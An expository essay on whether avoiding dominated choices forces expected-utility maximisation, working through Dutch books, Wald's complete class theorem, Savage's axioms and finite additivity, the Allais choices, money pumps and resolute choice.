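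Whether we can count mixtures depends on how Alice would get them. If she can divide her land, she ends up with 5 of each fruit. If she flips a coin between 10 apples and 10 oranges, she gets 5 of each only on average. The AI researcher John Wentworth points out in a comment on his post *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* that randomising removes the dents if we judge options by their expected amounts. But the coin always leaves Alice with only one kind of fruit, so if she is making fruit salad, she would rather have 4 of each for certain. To say that the coin flip dominates that choice, we would have to assume that she cares only about average amounts of fruit. This assumption is already a rule for valuing gambles, which is what the argument for expected utility is supposed to establish.

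### One set of prices for many choices

Each undominated choice from a convex menu has its own weights, and choices from different menus can imply different exchange rates even if none of them is wasteful on its own. Surgery and the emergency room might each spend their own budgets as well as possible, yet the hospital could save four more lives by moving money between them.

Suppose the fruit Alice takes from several menus goes into a common total, she cares only about that total, and what she takes from one menu doesn't change what the others offer. If each menu is convex and her total is undominated, then her choices from all the menus must fit a single set of weights. The set of possible totals is also convex, so the theorem gives weights at which her total is worth the most. Her choice from each menu must also be worth the most at those weights, because otherwise she could replace it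 with a more valuable option and raise the total's value.

Wentworth illustrates the idea with the dictator of a small archipelago under a trade embargo. The dictator wants to build as much as possible but has to grow enough bananas to feed the workers. He should assign banana growing to the people and islands that give up the least construction per banana. Nobody buys or sells anything, but his plan still implies an exchange rate between bananas and construction.

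Once we know the exchange rates, we can make each choice separately. In another of Wentworth's examples, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3 in the system as a whole. Suppose someone can use the same resources to produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana. Those amounts are worth 1, 2 and 0.75, so that person should produce oranges, even though a whole banana is worth more than an orange.

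Exchange rates can differ between choices whose results don't add up to a single total. Suppose Alice trades 4 apples for an orange in January, then trades an orange for 2 apples in July. If fruit keeps for six months, she would have had two more apples by making neither trade. If it rots within weeks, a January orange and a July orange are different goods, and she can value each at its own rate without wasting anything.

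## From undominated bets to probabilities

An apple that Alice gets only if a coin lands heads is a different good from one she gets only if it lands tails, just as a January orange and a July orange were different goods. She can trade either for an apple she is sure to get. If she avoids dominated strategies, the rates at which she makes these trades must obey some of the rules of probability.

### Dutch books

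*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails. You offer them a bet that costs one apple and pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. They calculate that it is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept. However the coin lands, they end up with 0.8 apples when they could have kept one.

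Probabilities that add up to less than 1 also lead to dominated choices. Suppose someone's probabilities for heads, tails and anything else add up to 0.9. You offer them 1.1 apples in each of the three cases, again for one apple. They value the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and refuse, although accepting would leave them better off whatever happened. So if exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities have to add up to 1.

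The usual version of this argument uses money. A ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and a market-maker will buy or sell any number of tickets at the prices they quote. If their prices for heads and tails add up to $1.30, you sell them both tickets and later pay out $1. If the prices add up to 90 cents, you buy both and later collect $1. A set of bets that loses the market-maker money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Market-makers can avoid one without pricing tickets accurately. If they price heads at 90 cents and tails at 10 cents when the coin is fair, they don't face a sure loss, though they will probably lose money over many flips.

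The market-maker's willingness to buy and sell at the same price is a strong assumption. Yudkowsky points out that it would be a bad policy in real life, because someone who wants to take the other side of a bet may know something the market-maker doesn't. Suppose someone buys heads tickets at 40 cents and sells them at 60, and does the same with tails. You would pay $1.20 to buy a pair of tickets from them and get 80 cents for selling them a pair, so you can't make a sure profit. This person avoids the Dutch book without settling on one probability for heads. The prices also reflect probabilities only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor in every outcome, an assumption a later section examines.

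### Conditional bets

A similar argument supports the rule for conditional probability. The probability that two things both happen should equal the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose a football match may be cancelled, and someone will trade these three tickets at the prices in Yudkowsky's example:

- *Match ticket.* It costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the match goes ahead.
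- *Conditional ticket.* It costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the home team wins. If the match is cancelled, the buyer gets the 70 cents back.
- *Joint ticket.* It costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the match goes ahead and the home team wins.

By the rule, the joint ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 dollars, so it is too cheap. You sell ten match tickets and ten conditional tickets, and buy ten joint tickets.

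| What happens | You receive | You pay | Your profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | $6 | $2 | $4 |
| Match, but no home win | $6 + $7 | $10 + $2 | $1 |
| Match and home win | $6 + $7 + $10 | $10 + $10 + $2 | $1 |

The 42 cents comes from building a joint ticket out of the other two. You spend 42 cents on seven-tenths of a match ticket. If there is no match, you get nothing. If there is one, you get 70 cents, which buys a conditional ticket that pays $1 if the home team wins. The combination pays exactly what a joint ticket pays in every case. If someone prices the two differently, you can buy the cheaper one from them, sell them the more expensive one, and keep the difference, which here is 22 cents whatever happens.

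These arguments show how an agent's probabilities must fit together, but they start with an agent that already multiplies payoffs by some numbers and adds up the results. Yudkowsky relies on Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that an agent has to use such numbers at all.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The theorem is easiest to understand when there are finitely many possible states of the world and exactly one of them is the true state. Suppose you are going out, it may rain or stay dry, and your options have these payoffs:

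| Option | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Raincoat | 5 | 8 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

Each option is a list of payoffs, (x₁, …, xₙ), with one number for each state, just as a basket of fruit can be listed with one number for each kind. If you can choose at random between options, and judge a random choice by its average payoff in each state, then every mixture of the lists is available and the set is convex. For any undominated option, the supporting hyperplane theorem then gives non-negative weights on the states such that no available option has a higher weighted sum of payoffs.

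We can divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. They now have the form of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the weighted total p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ is the option's expected payoff. Statisticians call these probabilities a *prior*, because they describe an opinion held before any evidence arrives. In the example, taking the raincoat is best if the probability of rain is between 2/7 and 4/7. Someone who takes it therefore acts as if they had a probability in that range, but we can't tell which one from their choice.

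If the raincoat leaks, its payoffs might fall to 3 in the rain and 6 in the dry. Neither of the other options dominates it, since it beats the umbrella in the dry and beats carrying nothing in the rain. But a coin flip between the other two averages 4 in the rain and 7 in the dry, which is better in both states. So no probability of rain makes the leaky raincoat the best choice. The umbrella beats it whenever the probability is above 2/7, and carrying nothing beats it whenever the probability is below 4/7.

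The theorem also covers learning, because an option can be a policy for responding to evidence, such as taking the umbrella only if the barometer falls. The policy's payoff in each state is an average over the readings that might occur in that state. If a policy has the highest expected payoff under some prior, following it amounts to updating that prior on the reading and choosing the best action, at least for readings that have a positive probability.

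The two directions of the result are not quite the same:

- If no option or mixture dominates an option, there is a prior under which it has the highest expected payoff, possibly tied with others. This prior may give some states a probability of zero.
- If an option has the highest expected payoff under a prior that gives every state a *positive* probability, nothing dominates it. A dominating option would be better in at least one state and worse in none, so it would have a higher expected payoff.

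The word "positive" matters for the same reason as in the fruit example. If you are certain it will stay dry, a hat worth 2 in the rain and 10 in the dry has the same expected payoff as going without anything, even though the hat dominates that option.

This gap also closes if there are finitely many options to mix. Cheng and Börgers prove that an option is then undominated if and only if it is best under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. If we count an option as dominated only when something else is better in *every* state, then it is undominated if and only if it is best under some prior, which may give some states zero probability. Their proof starts with an option that is not best under any prior and constructs a mixture that dominates it. For example, compared with the leaky raincoat, the umbrella gains 5 in the rain and loses 2 in the dry, while going without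 loses 3 in the rain and gains 4 in the dry. Choosing between those two with a fair coin gains 1 on average in both states. The separating hyperplane gives the probabilities for the mixture in this proof, whereas in the earlier argument it gave the probabilities of the states.

Besides beliefs, their theorems cover cases where the unknown "situation" is the agent's attitude to risk, or the decision for which it will use a piece of information. In each case, under suitable conditions, the undominated options are the ones that would be best in some situation. Cheng and Börgers point out that this limits what we can predict. If every undominated option is best under some belief, an observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can't rule out any of those options.

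### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, and that each state has a scale of payoffs the agent is willing to average. For example, the argument against the leaky raincoat assumes that a coin flip between 8 and 0 is worth 4. Like the person making fruit salad, an agent that disliked such coin flips could reject the argument without making any mistake about the weather.

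The complete class theorem therefore assumes the expected-utility formula for gambles with known odds and extends it to events whose odds are unknown. This extension is substantial, but the theorem doesn't derive expected utility from dominance alone. The weights also may not be the agent's degrees of belief, since doubling all the payoffs for rain and halving the relative weight of rain would leave every choice the same. A later section discusses this problem.

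### An undominated choice without a prior

The LessWrong post *Let's look for coherence theorems* assumes less. It considers games in which the player knows the rules but not the hidden state, and the rules fix only which outcomes are better than others, not by how much. It conjectures that any strategy in such a game is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that respects this order.

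The post disproves the conjecture with a simple game. You can refuse to play, in which case nothing happens. If you play, you pick a whole number and win unless it matches a hidden number. Winning is better than not playing, and losing is worse.

Refusing is undominated because every number you could pick loses in some state. But no expected-utility maximiser would refuse. Suppose you think losing is a thousand times as bad as winning is good. At most a million numbers can each have a probability of one in a million or more, so some number must have a smaller probability. If you pick it, you almost certainly win, and your expected loss is less than a thousandth of the value of winning. The same reasoning works however bad losing is.

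The counterexample fails if we specify the payoffs and allow random choices. If losing is a thousand times as bad as winning is good, you can pick at random from 2,000 numbers. Your chance of losing is at most 1 in 2,000 in any state, so your expected payoff is positive in every state and this strategy dominates refusing. But if we know only the order of the outcomes, we can't say how many numbers are enough. Every random choice gives at least one number some chance of being picked, and if losing is bad enough, refusing is better in the state where that number is hidden.

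A commenter objected that the definition of dominance was too strict, because a strategy of turning down every bet that could lose passes up free money. The author replied that we can't appeal to good odds when we are trying to prove that odds exist. This seems right as a reply on behalf of the conjecture's critics. Wanting agents to take good bets is reasonable, but it requires more of them than avoiding dominated strategies.

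The author believes that the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for one-turn games, and leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns. The one-turn claim must also require a finite list of actions, because letting the player name a number or refuse would turn the counterexample into a one-turn game.

### How Savage derives probabilities

Savage starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes, without assuming probabilities or numerical payoffs. An *act* is any way of assigning an outcome to each state. A real person can choose only a few of these acts, but *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that Savage thought it reasonable to assume that an ideally rational agent could compare any two of them, even hypothetically.

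The agent's preferences over acts must satisfy seven postulates. The first requires a complete and transitive ranking. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, is related to the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them depends only on the other states. Under the sixth postulate, if the agent prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that substituting this outcome on any one of them doesn't change the preference.

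The probabilities come from choices between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize when A happens than win the same prize when B happens, it considers A more likely. To get numbers, we divide the states into many events that the agent considers equally likely. If there are 1,000 of them, each has a probability of 1/1,000. If it takes 250 of them to cover another event, that event's probability is about 0.25, and a finer division gives a more precise figure. We can now treat acts as lotteries and apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to get utilities, as *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* describes.

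*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) gives the full result. An agent's preferences satisfy the seven postulates if and only if they rank acts by expected utility, with a bounded utility function and unique probabilities for events.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that Savage's postulate about small events conflicts with ordinary risk aversion. People may prefer one gamble to another, then switch when a slight change turns the second into a sure gain. This objection works only to the extent that the small probabilities in such choices count as small events in Savage's sense, since he lets us divide the states as finely as we like.

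Savage's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, but we might still expect it to rule them out. An agent with a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome should surely notice when one act yields more than another in every state.

### An improvement that adds no expected utility

In fact, such an agent can be indifferent between the two acts. Suppose the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one of which will come up. Savage's postulates imply that we can divide any event of positive probability into parts whose probabilities are in any proportions we like. We can't divide an event that contains only one number, so each number must have probability zero.

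Savage requires only *finite additivity*, which means that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up. This allows every number to have zero probability even though one of them is certain to come up. *Countable additivity* rules this out because it requires probabilities to add up over an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events too, and an infinite sum of zeros is zero. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) describes a "uniform" distribution that is only finitely additive. Under it, an even number comes up with probability 1/2, a multiple of seven with probability 1/7, and a number from any given finite list with probability zero.

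Now compare an act that pays nothing with an act that pays £1/n if the number n comes up. The second act pays more whichever number comes up, so it dominates the first. Suppose the agent's utility equals the amount it receives in pounds. The first 1,000 numbers have a combined probability of zero, so the payments on those numbers add nothing to the second act's expected utility. The payment on every other number is less than £0.001, so the act's expected utility is less than 0.001. If we set aside the first million numbers instead, the limit falls to 0.000001. We can make this limit as small as we like by setting aside more numbers, so the act's expected utility must be exactly zero.

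The agent is therefore indifferent between the acts, and taking nothing maximises its expected utility. This resembles the hat example, where a prior of zero for rain made a dominated choice look optimal. We could fix that by giving rain a small positive probability, but Savage's postulates don't allow us to do this for every number.

Stinchcombe traces versions of this example to Ernest Adams in 1962 and to Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish in 1983. Peter Wakker used another in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993), whose title contradicts what most people had believed about the axioms. In 2026, the decision theorist Shuo Li announced a more general result in the post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, based on proofs written with Jingni Yang. If the outcomes form a continuous range, such as amounts of money, every preference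 ranking that satisfies Savage's postulates on a countable set of states includes a tie between some act and another that dominates it. The result holds for all the probabilities Savage's theory permits, not just the uniform one.

For larger sets of states, such as the points on a line, Li's proof needs an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility. With it, Li can find an event that has positive probability but consists of an infinite sequence of pieces that each have zero probability. The rest of the construction is much the same, with a bonus that shrinks from one piece to the next. It also works if utility isn't proportional to money. An increasing utility function can have only countably many jumps, so we can always start from an amount at which a small enough bonus adds very little utility.

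*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the same construction and lists ways to block it. One is to add dominance as a separate axiom, which in this setting means giving up one of Savage's. Another is to restrict the outcomes. Wakker had already shown that the problem doesn't arise for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, because their bonuses can't keep shrinking.

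When two acts tie in expected utility, the agent can always take the dominating one and still maximise expected utility. But if it strictly preferred that act, as dominance seems to require, its preferences would no longer satisfy Savage's postulates. Li claims only that Savage's axioms don't guarantee the protection against dominated choices that coherence arguments are meant to establish, not that expected utility is wrong.

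### Sure losses for an expected-utility maximiser

The loss in the example is also very small. As Stinchcombe observes, for any positive amount, the probability that the bonus exceeds it is zero. It would be reasonable to ignore this if it were the only problem with finitely additive probabilities, but they can also lead to fixed losses.

In an example from Adams, half of the probability is spread evenly over all the whole numbers, so no single number gets any of it. The other half is divided so that 1 has a probability of 1/4, 2 has a probability of 1/8, and so on. For each number there is a bet that pays a sure amount equal to the number's probability but costs 0.9 if that number comes up. The first bet pays 0.25 for certain and has a 1/4 chance of costing 0.9, so its expected value is 0.025. Every other bet also has a positive expected value, and so does any finite collection of them.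 But someone who accepts them all receives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.5 and pays 0.9 once, so they lose 0.4 whichever number comes up.

Seidenfeld and Schervish's example needs only two trades, so it avoids the objection that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Someone flips a fair coin and then announces a whole number. If the coin lands tails, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it lands heads, the number follows Adams's distribution, so each number is half as likely as after tails. The agent therefore knows beforehand that its probability for heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever number it hears.

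The agent has a bet that pays 0 on heads and 60 on tails, measured in units of utility. Before the announcement, the bet is worth 30 to the agent, so it will pay 1 to exchange the bet for a sure 35. After the announcement, whatever the number, the bet is worth 40, so the agent will pay 1 to change back, which leaves it with its original bet and a loss of 2.

An agent that used backward induction would refuse the first trade, because it could see where the trade would lead. But we can still exploit this agent by reversing the order, as in the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose it starts with the sure 35 and will be offered a free swap for the bet after the announcement. It knows it would accept, and it currently values the bet at 30, so it will pay 1 now to cancel the later offer, which leaves it with 34. It could have kept 35 by refusing both offers, so it has followed a dominated strategy while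 maximising expected utility at every step.

Both distributions assign positive probability to individual numbers, which Savage's postulates rule out. Stinchcombe notes that similar money pumps exist without this feature but are less convenient to write down.

### The cost of countable additivity

The standard repair is to require countable additivity. To see why this restores dominance, suppose one act is better than another throughout some event with positive probability. We can group the states in the event by how much utility the better act adds: more than 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. If every group had zero probability, the whole event would have zero probability by countable additivity, so at least one group must have positive probability. The gain on that group raises expected utility.

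This repair fails for the whole numbers if we keep Savage's other assumptions, because if each number had zero probability, the total would also be zero. We need a larger set of states, such as the points on a line from 0 to 1, with the probability of an interval equal to its length. Each point then has zero probability, but no infinite sequence of points covers the line.

The drawback is that some sets of points are too irregular to have a length, so the agent has no probability for them and can't evaluate a bet on them. Savage wanted probabilities for all sets of states. In *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, Liu quotes him as preferring to treat countable additivity as "a special hypothesis in certain contexts". His main mathematical reason was that we can extend length to every set of points if we require only finite additivity, but not if we require countable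 additivity.

How much this matters depends on what we want from the theory. Li argues that a fully general AI system should be able to evaluate every act, so excluding some acts weakens the claim that coherence requires expected-utility maximisation. But Stinchcombe points out that we can change an allowed act's outcome in any single state however we like, and the act will still be allowed. The restriction excludes only certain infinitely complicated combinations of outcomes, and it is hard to think of a practical decision that depends on one.

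Stinchcombe proposes enlarging the original set of states with new ones that carry the probability that seemed to go missing. In the example with the shrinking bonus, all the probability then falls on new states where the bonus is zero. The agent has good reason to be indifferent, because the states in which it would gain have a combined probability of zero. But some sets in the larger space still have no probability, and the new states can be mathematically peculiar.

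An agent that can distinguish only finitely many states has none of these problems. But Savage's theorem doesn't apply to it either, because his postulates require infinitely many states. The argument that such an agent should have probabilities has to rely on Dutch books or the complete class theorem, and both start with payoffs the agent can already average.

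## Independence, and whether an agent may stick to a plan

The justification for averaging payoffs has to come from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, whatever it gets otherwise. Most rivals to expected utility theory give up this axiom and keep the others, so the dominance argument against them depends on whether an agent that breaks the axiom must follow a dominated strategy.

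### Linearity in probability

Write V(X) for how much an agent values the lottery X. Given the other axioms, independence lets us choose V so that

V(pX + (1 − p)Z) = pV(X) + (1 − p)V(Z).

If we compare this lottery with pY + (1 − p)Z, the Z terms cancel and the difference in value is p(V(X) − V(Y)). Halving p halves the advantage but can't reverse it.

We can also see this on a graph. Suppose the only prizes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million. We put the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of $5 million on the vertical axis, and the rest is the chance of $1 million. Each lottery is then a point. If the agent is indifferent between two points, independence and the other axioms make it indifferent to every mixture of them, and these mixtures form the straight line between the points. If we mix both points with a third lottery in the same proportion, both move the same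 fraction of the way towards it. The line between the new points is therefore parallel to the first, and the agent is indifferent between the points on it too. So the agent's indifference curves are straight and parallel, as they would be if it multiplied each prize's probability by a fixed number for that prize and added up the results.

One consequence is that an extra 1% chance of a prize, taken from the chance of nothing, is always worth the same, whether it raises the chance of the prize from 0% to 1% or from 99% to 100%.

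### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people seem to break independence. A simple version goes like this:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

A common pattern is to take A in the first choice and B in the second. Suppose Ruth chooses this way, and try to find utilities that fit. We can set the utility of winning nothing to 0, because adding the same number to every utility leaves all the rankings alone. Her choices then require:

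- *First choice.* u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m).
- *Second choice.* 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m).

These contradict each other, so no utility function fits Ruth's choices. Having little use for the extra $4 million would explain why she takes the certain million, but it would also lead her to take A in the second choice, because the second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip that gives her nothing on tails.

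Ruth may still be following a definite rule. Suppose she values $5 million at 1.3 times as much as $1 million, and counts a 90% chance as 0.7, a 50% chance as 0.4 and a 45% chance as 0.37. If $1 million for certain is worth 1 to her, a 90% chance of $5 million is worth 0.91, which is less. But a 45% chance of $5 million is worth 0.481, which is more than the 0.4 she gets from a 50% chance of $1 million. Rank-dependent utility works roughly like this. The economist John Quiggin proposed it in 1982 to describe how people choose, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of it as an account of how they may rationally choose.

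### The two-penny pump

Suppose someone will flip a fair coin at noon. On tails, Ruth gets nothing. On heads, she gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a ticket with a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B.

The switch starts at A, so in the morning Ruth has a 50% chance of $1 million. She would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands heads. She now prefers a certain million to the 90% ticket, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has spent two pennies and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed tails, she would have spent one penny for no benefit. Leaving the switch alone would have been better in either case, so she has followed a dominated strategy.

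Foresight stops this pump, just as it stopped the standard pump for cyclic preferences. Ruth can see that she would move the switch back on heads, so the first penny would buy her nothing. She declines to pay it and keeps her 50% chance of $1 million. Decision theorists call this use of backward induction *sophisticated choice*. Ruth would rather pay one penny, leave the switch at B and have a 45% chance of $5 million, but she can't rely on herself to leave the switch alone. The plan she settles for isn't dominated, because the one she prefers would sometimes leave her with nothing when this one would give her $1 million.

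*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post by Ihor on the forum LessWrong, at first described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Thornley objected in the comments that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and Ihor added a correction. The exploiter only has to change the starting position and ask for the money earlier.

### A pump that works despite foresight

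This time the switch starts at B, so Ruth already has the 45% chance of $5 million that she prefers. Before the flip, the exploiter offers to lock the switch for a penny. If she refuses, she can move it for free after the flip. This is an instance of the Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and its decision tree looks like this:

- **Ruth pays a penny to lock the switch.**
  - Heads: she gets the 90% ticket, minus a penny.
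  - Tails: she gets nothing, minus a penny.
- **Ruth refuses to pay.**
  - Heads: she chooses again.
    - She leaves the switch at B and gets the 90% ticket.
    - She moves the switch to A and gets $1 million.
  - Tails: she gets nothing.

Ruth reasons backward from her last choice. On heads she would move the switch to A, because she prefers a certain million to the ticket, so refusing to pay gives her a 50% chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, minus a penny. She prefers that as long as her preference is worth more than a penny to her, so she pays. But if she had refused and then left the switch alone, she would have had the same chance of $5 million and been a penny better off however the coin landed.

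As in the Upfront Money Pump, she has no more choices to make once she pays, so the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake.

Allais's own example needs a slightly different argument, because the two choices share an 89% chance of the same prize instead of differing by a coin flip:

| Gamble | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| 2 | $0 | $5m | $1m |
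| 3 | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) lets a fair coin decide which pair someone chooses from. On heads they choose between 1 and 2, and on tails between 3 and 4. If gambles 1 and 4 each cost a penny, a person with Allais's preferences still takes them. Before the flip, their overall chances are 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing, always minus a penny. Someone who planned to take gambles 2 and 3 would have the same chances without the charge. Foresight doesn't help the person avoid the charge, because they have nothing to decide before the coin lands.

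The argument assumes that if two lotteries have the same probabilities but every prize in one is a little worse, that one is less desirable. Buchak accepts an even stronger principle, so defenders of Allais's preferences can't easily object to this step. The loss isn't a penny in every case, because the two plans can win in different cases. The book turns the example into a proper money pump by adding an opening offer. The agent starts with the combination of gambles 2 and 3 and can pay a penny to keep it, while the later swaps cost two pennies each.

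### What the pump leaves to the other axioms

Ruth's preferences reverse when we add the coin flip. The expected-utility theorem also has to rule out a milder violation, in which an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. The pump doesn't work directly on this agent, because it requires the agent to strictly prefer the second mixture.

*Money-Pump Arguments* gets round this by "souring" X, which means making it slightly worse while the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing the soured X must be worse than the original mixture, so it must also be worse than the mixture containing Y. The agent therefore prefers the soured X to Y but prefers the mixtures the other way round, which is the pattern that made Ruth pay. This step relies on transitivity and on the principle that worsening one possible outcome of a lottery makes the whole lottery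 worse. Both are plausible, but the second already excludes an agent that ignores small changes to unlikely outcomes. Gustafsson also needs completeness to rule out agents that have no preference either way between the mixtures.

### Hammond's two conditions

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from general principles about decisions that unfold over time, without relying on an exploiter. In the version of the result that *On The Independence Axiom* gives, there are two conditions:

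- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent follows through on the plans it makes.
- *Consequentialism.* When the agent reaches a choice, it considers only what can still happen from there. This is a claim about how to treat a decision tree and has nothing to do with consequentialism in ethics.

Consequentialism and dynamic consistency imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. It will reach a choice between them with probability p, and otherwise it gets Z. Once it reaches the choice, Z can no longer happen, so by consequentialism it picks X. By dynamic consistency, it must also have planned to pick X. At the outset, the plan to pick X was the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z and the plan to pick Y was pY + (1 − p)Z, so the agent can't have preferred the second lottery. If we also require that every plan the agent finds acceptable at the outset remains acceptable later, it can't have been indifferent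 between the two lotteries either.

Gustafsson calls the second condition *decision-tree separability*. In his version, whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Every pump so far has used this principle. When we worked out what Ruth would do on heads, we assumed she would choose between the million and the ticket as if nobody had flipped a coin.

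### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this condition in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent compares complete plans at the start, adopts the one it likes best and carries it out, even if it would have made a later choice differently without a plan. If Ruth is resolute, she refuses to pay for the lock. When the coin lands heads, she leaves the switch at B and takes her ticket. She pays nothing and has, from the start, the 45% chance of $5 million that she most wanted.

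After the coin lands heads, she prefers $1 million to the ticket and could take it, but she doesn't. Her reasoning is hard to explain. *Money-Pump Arguments* goes through the explanations in the literature and rejects each of them.

Perhaps Ruth acts against her preference. One could defend this by pointing out that without her resolve she would have paid the penny. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to carry it out. After heads, paying for the lock is no longer an option, and the alternative to keeping the ticket is a million dollars, which she prefers.

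Perhaps adopting the plan changes Ruth's preferences, so that after heads she really does want the ticket more. Then she escapes the pump, but only by giving up the preferences it was meant to show are irrational. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the argument. He adds that if Ruth can change her preferences at will, doing so is an extra option that belongs in the tree, and an exploiter could set up a situation where it wouldn't be worthwhile. He says the same about an agent whose plans make it unable to act differently later, since binding itself is also an option.

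Ruth might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. A million dollars with a broken plan is then a different outcome from a million dollars alone, and she may like it less than the ticket. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this, because having once made a plan gives her no reason to follow it now. He acknowledges that this judgment goes beyond purely formal decision theory, which doesn't restrict what an agent may want. A later section considers what happens to the axioms without such restrictions.

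Ihor says that a resolute agent avoids the dilemma because its preferences are about whole plans and never change. At noon, Ruth still prefers the plan that gives her the ticket if the coin lands heads. She seems to act against her preferences only if we ask what she would choose if the game began at noon. This position is consistent, but it means that knowing she prefers a certain million to a 90% ticket isn't enough to predict what she will do when offered exactly that choice. We also have to know what might have happened earlier. Suppose her sister wants the same things as Ruth but first hears about the game after the coin has landed heads. The sister moves the switch to A while Ruth leaves it at B, although they have the same options and the same future. The only difference is that Ruth made a plan when tails was still possible.

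Gustafsson's objection doesn't show that Ruth loses anything. Her plan is undominated, and she does better by her own original standards than a sophisticated chooser with the same preferences. Still, it is reasonable to find resolute choice strange, and Gustafsson is probably right that many people who are attracted to it haven't worked out what it involves. The pumps show that an agent can't violate independence, ignore what can no longer happen and be safe from exploitation all at once, but they don't show which of the three to give up. The case for independence as a requirement of reason is fairly strong, since decision-tree separability is a plausible principle. The case is much weaker as a prediction of how capable agents will behave, because an agent that notices it is losing money could prevent further losses by learning to keep to its plans.

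### Does keeping to a plan mean giving up independence?

A resolute agent can still satisfy independence, since it may rank its plans by expected utility. To defend Ruth's preferences, we need a reason to rank plans in some other way. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein that suggests there is no such reason. If one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive before you see the result. Ruth knows in the morning that heads will make her prefer A to B and that tails will make no difference, so she should already prefer A.

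Ihor accepts this argument for an imaginary being that surveys all possible histories at once and picks a complete plan, but denies that agents who live through time are like that. This objection is odd, because a resolute agent does pick a complete plan at the outset. A better reply is that Fallenstein's principle, like decision-tree separability, is plausible, but an agent such as Ruth can ignore it without losing money.

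The post also appeals to *updateless* decision theories, which tell an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher whose comment Ihor quotes, argues that every justification of utility assumes agents stop caring about possibilities their observations have ruled out. This fairly describes Hammond's second condition. But one commenter points out that an updateless agent can still have a utility function over the results of its policies and obey independence when choosing among them. So updatelessness at most removes one argument for the axiom.

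### The appeal to long-run growth

Ihor's positive case comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose you can bet repeatedly on a fair coin, and your stake grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. If you stake everything each time, your average wealth grows by 5% a round, but only because of a few extremely lucky sequences. One head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Your wealth grows fastest in the long run if you stake a quarter of it each time. One head and one tail then multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so over many rounds you will almost certainly get richer.

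This is a good reason not to maximise expected money when bets compound, but, as several commenters noticed, it isn't a reason to abandon expected utility. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also stakes a quarter, and it satisfies independence. It would stake a quarter in every round even if it forgot its plan and chose afresh, so it doesn't need resolve to follow the plan. Another commenter observed that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plans, so Ihor would need an example in which someone maximising growth keeps to a plan they would otherwise abandon.

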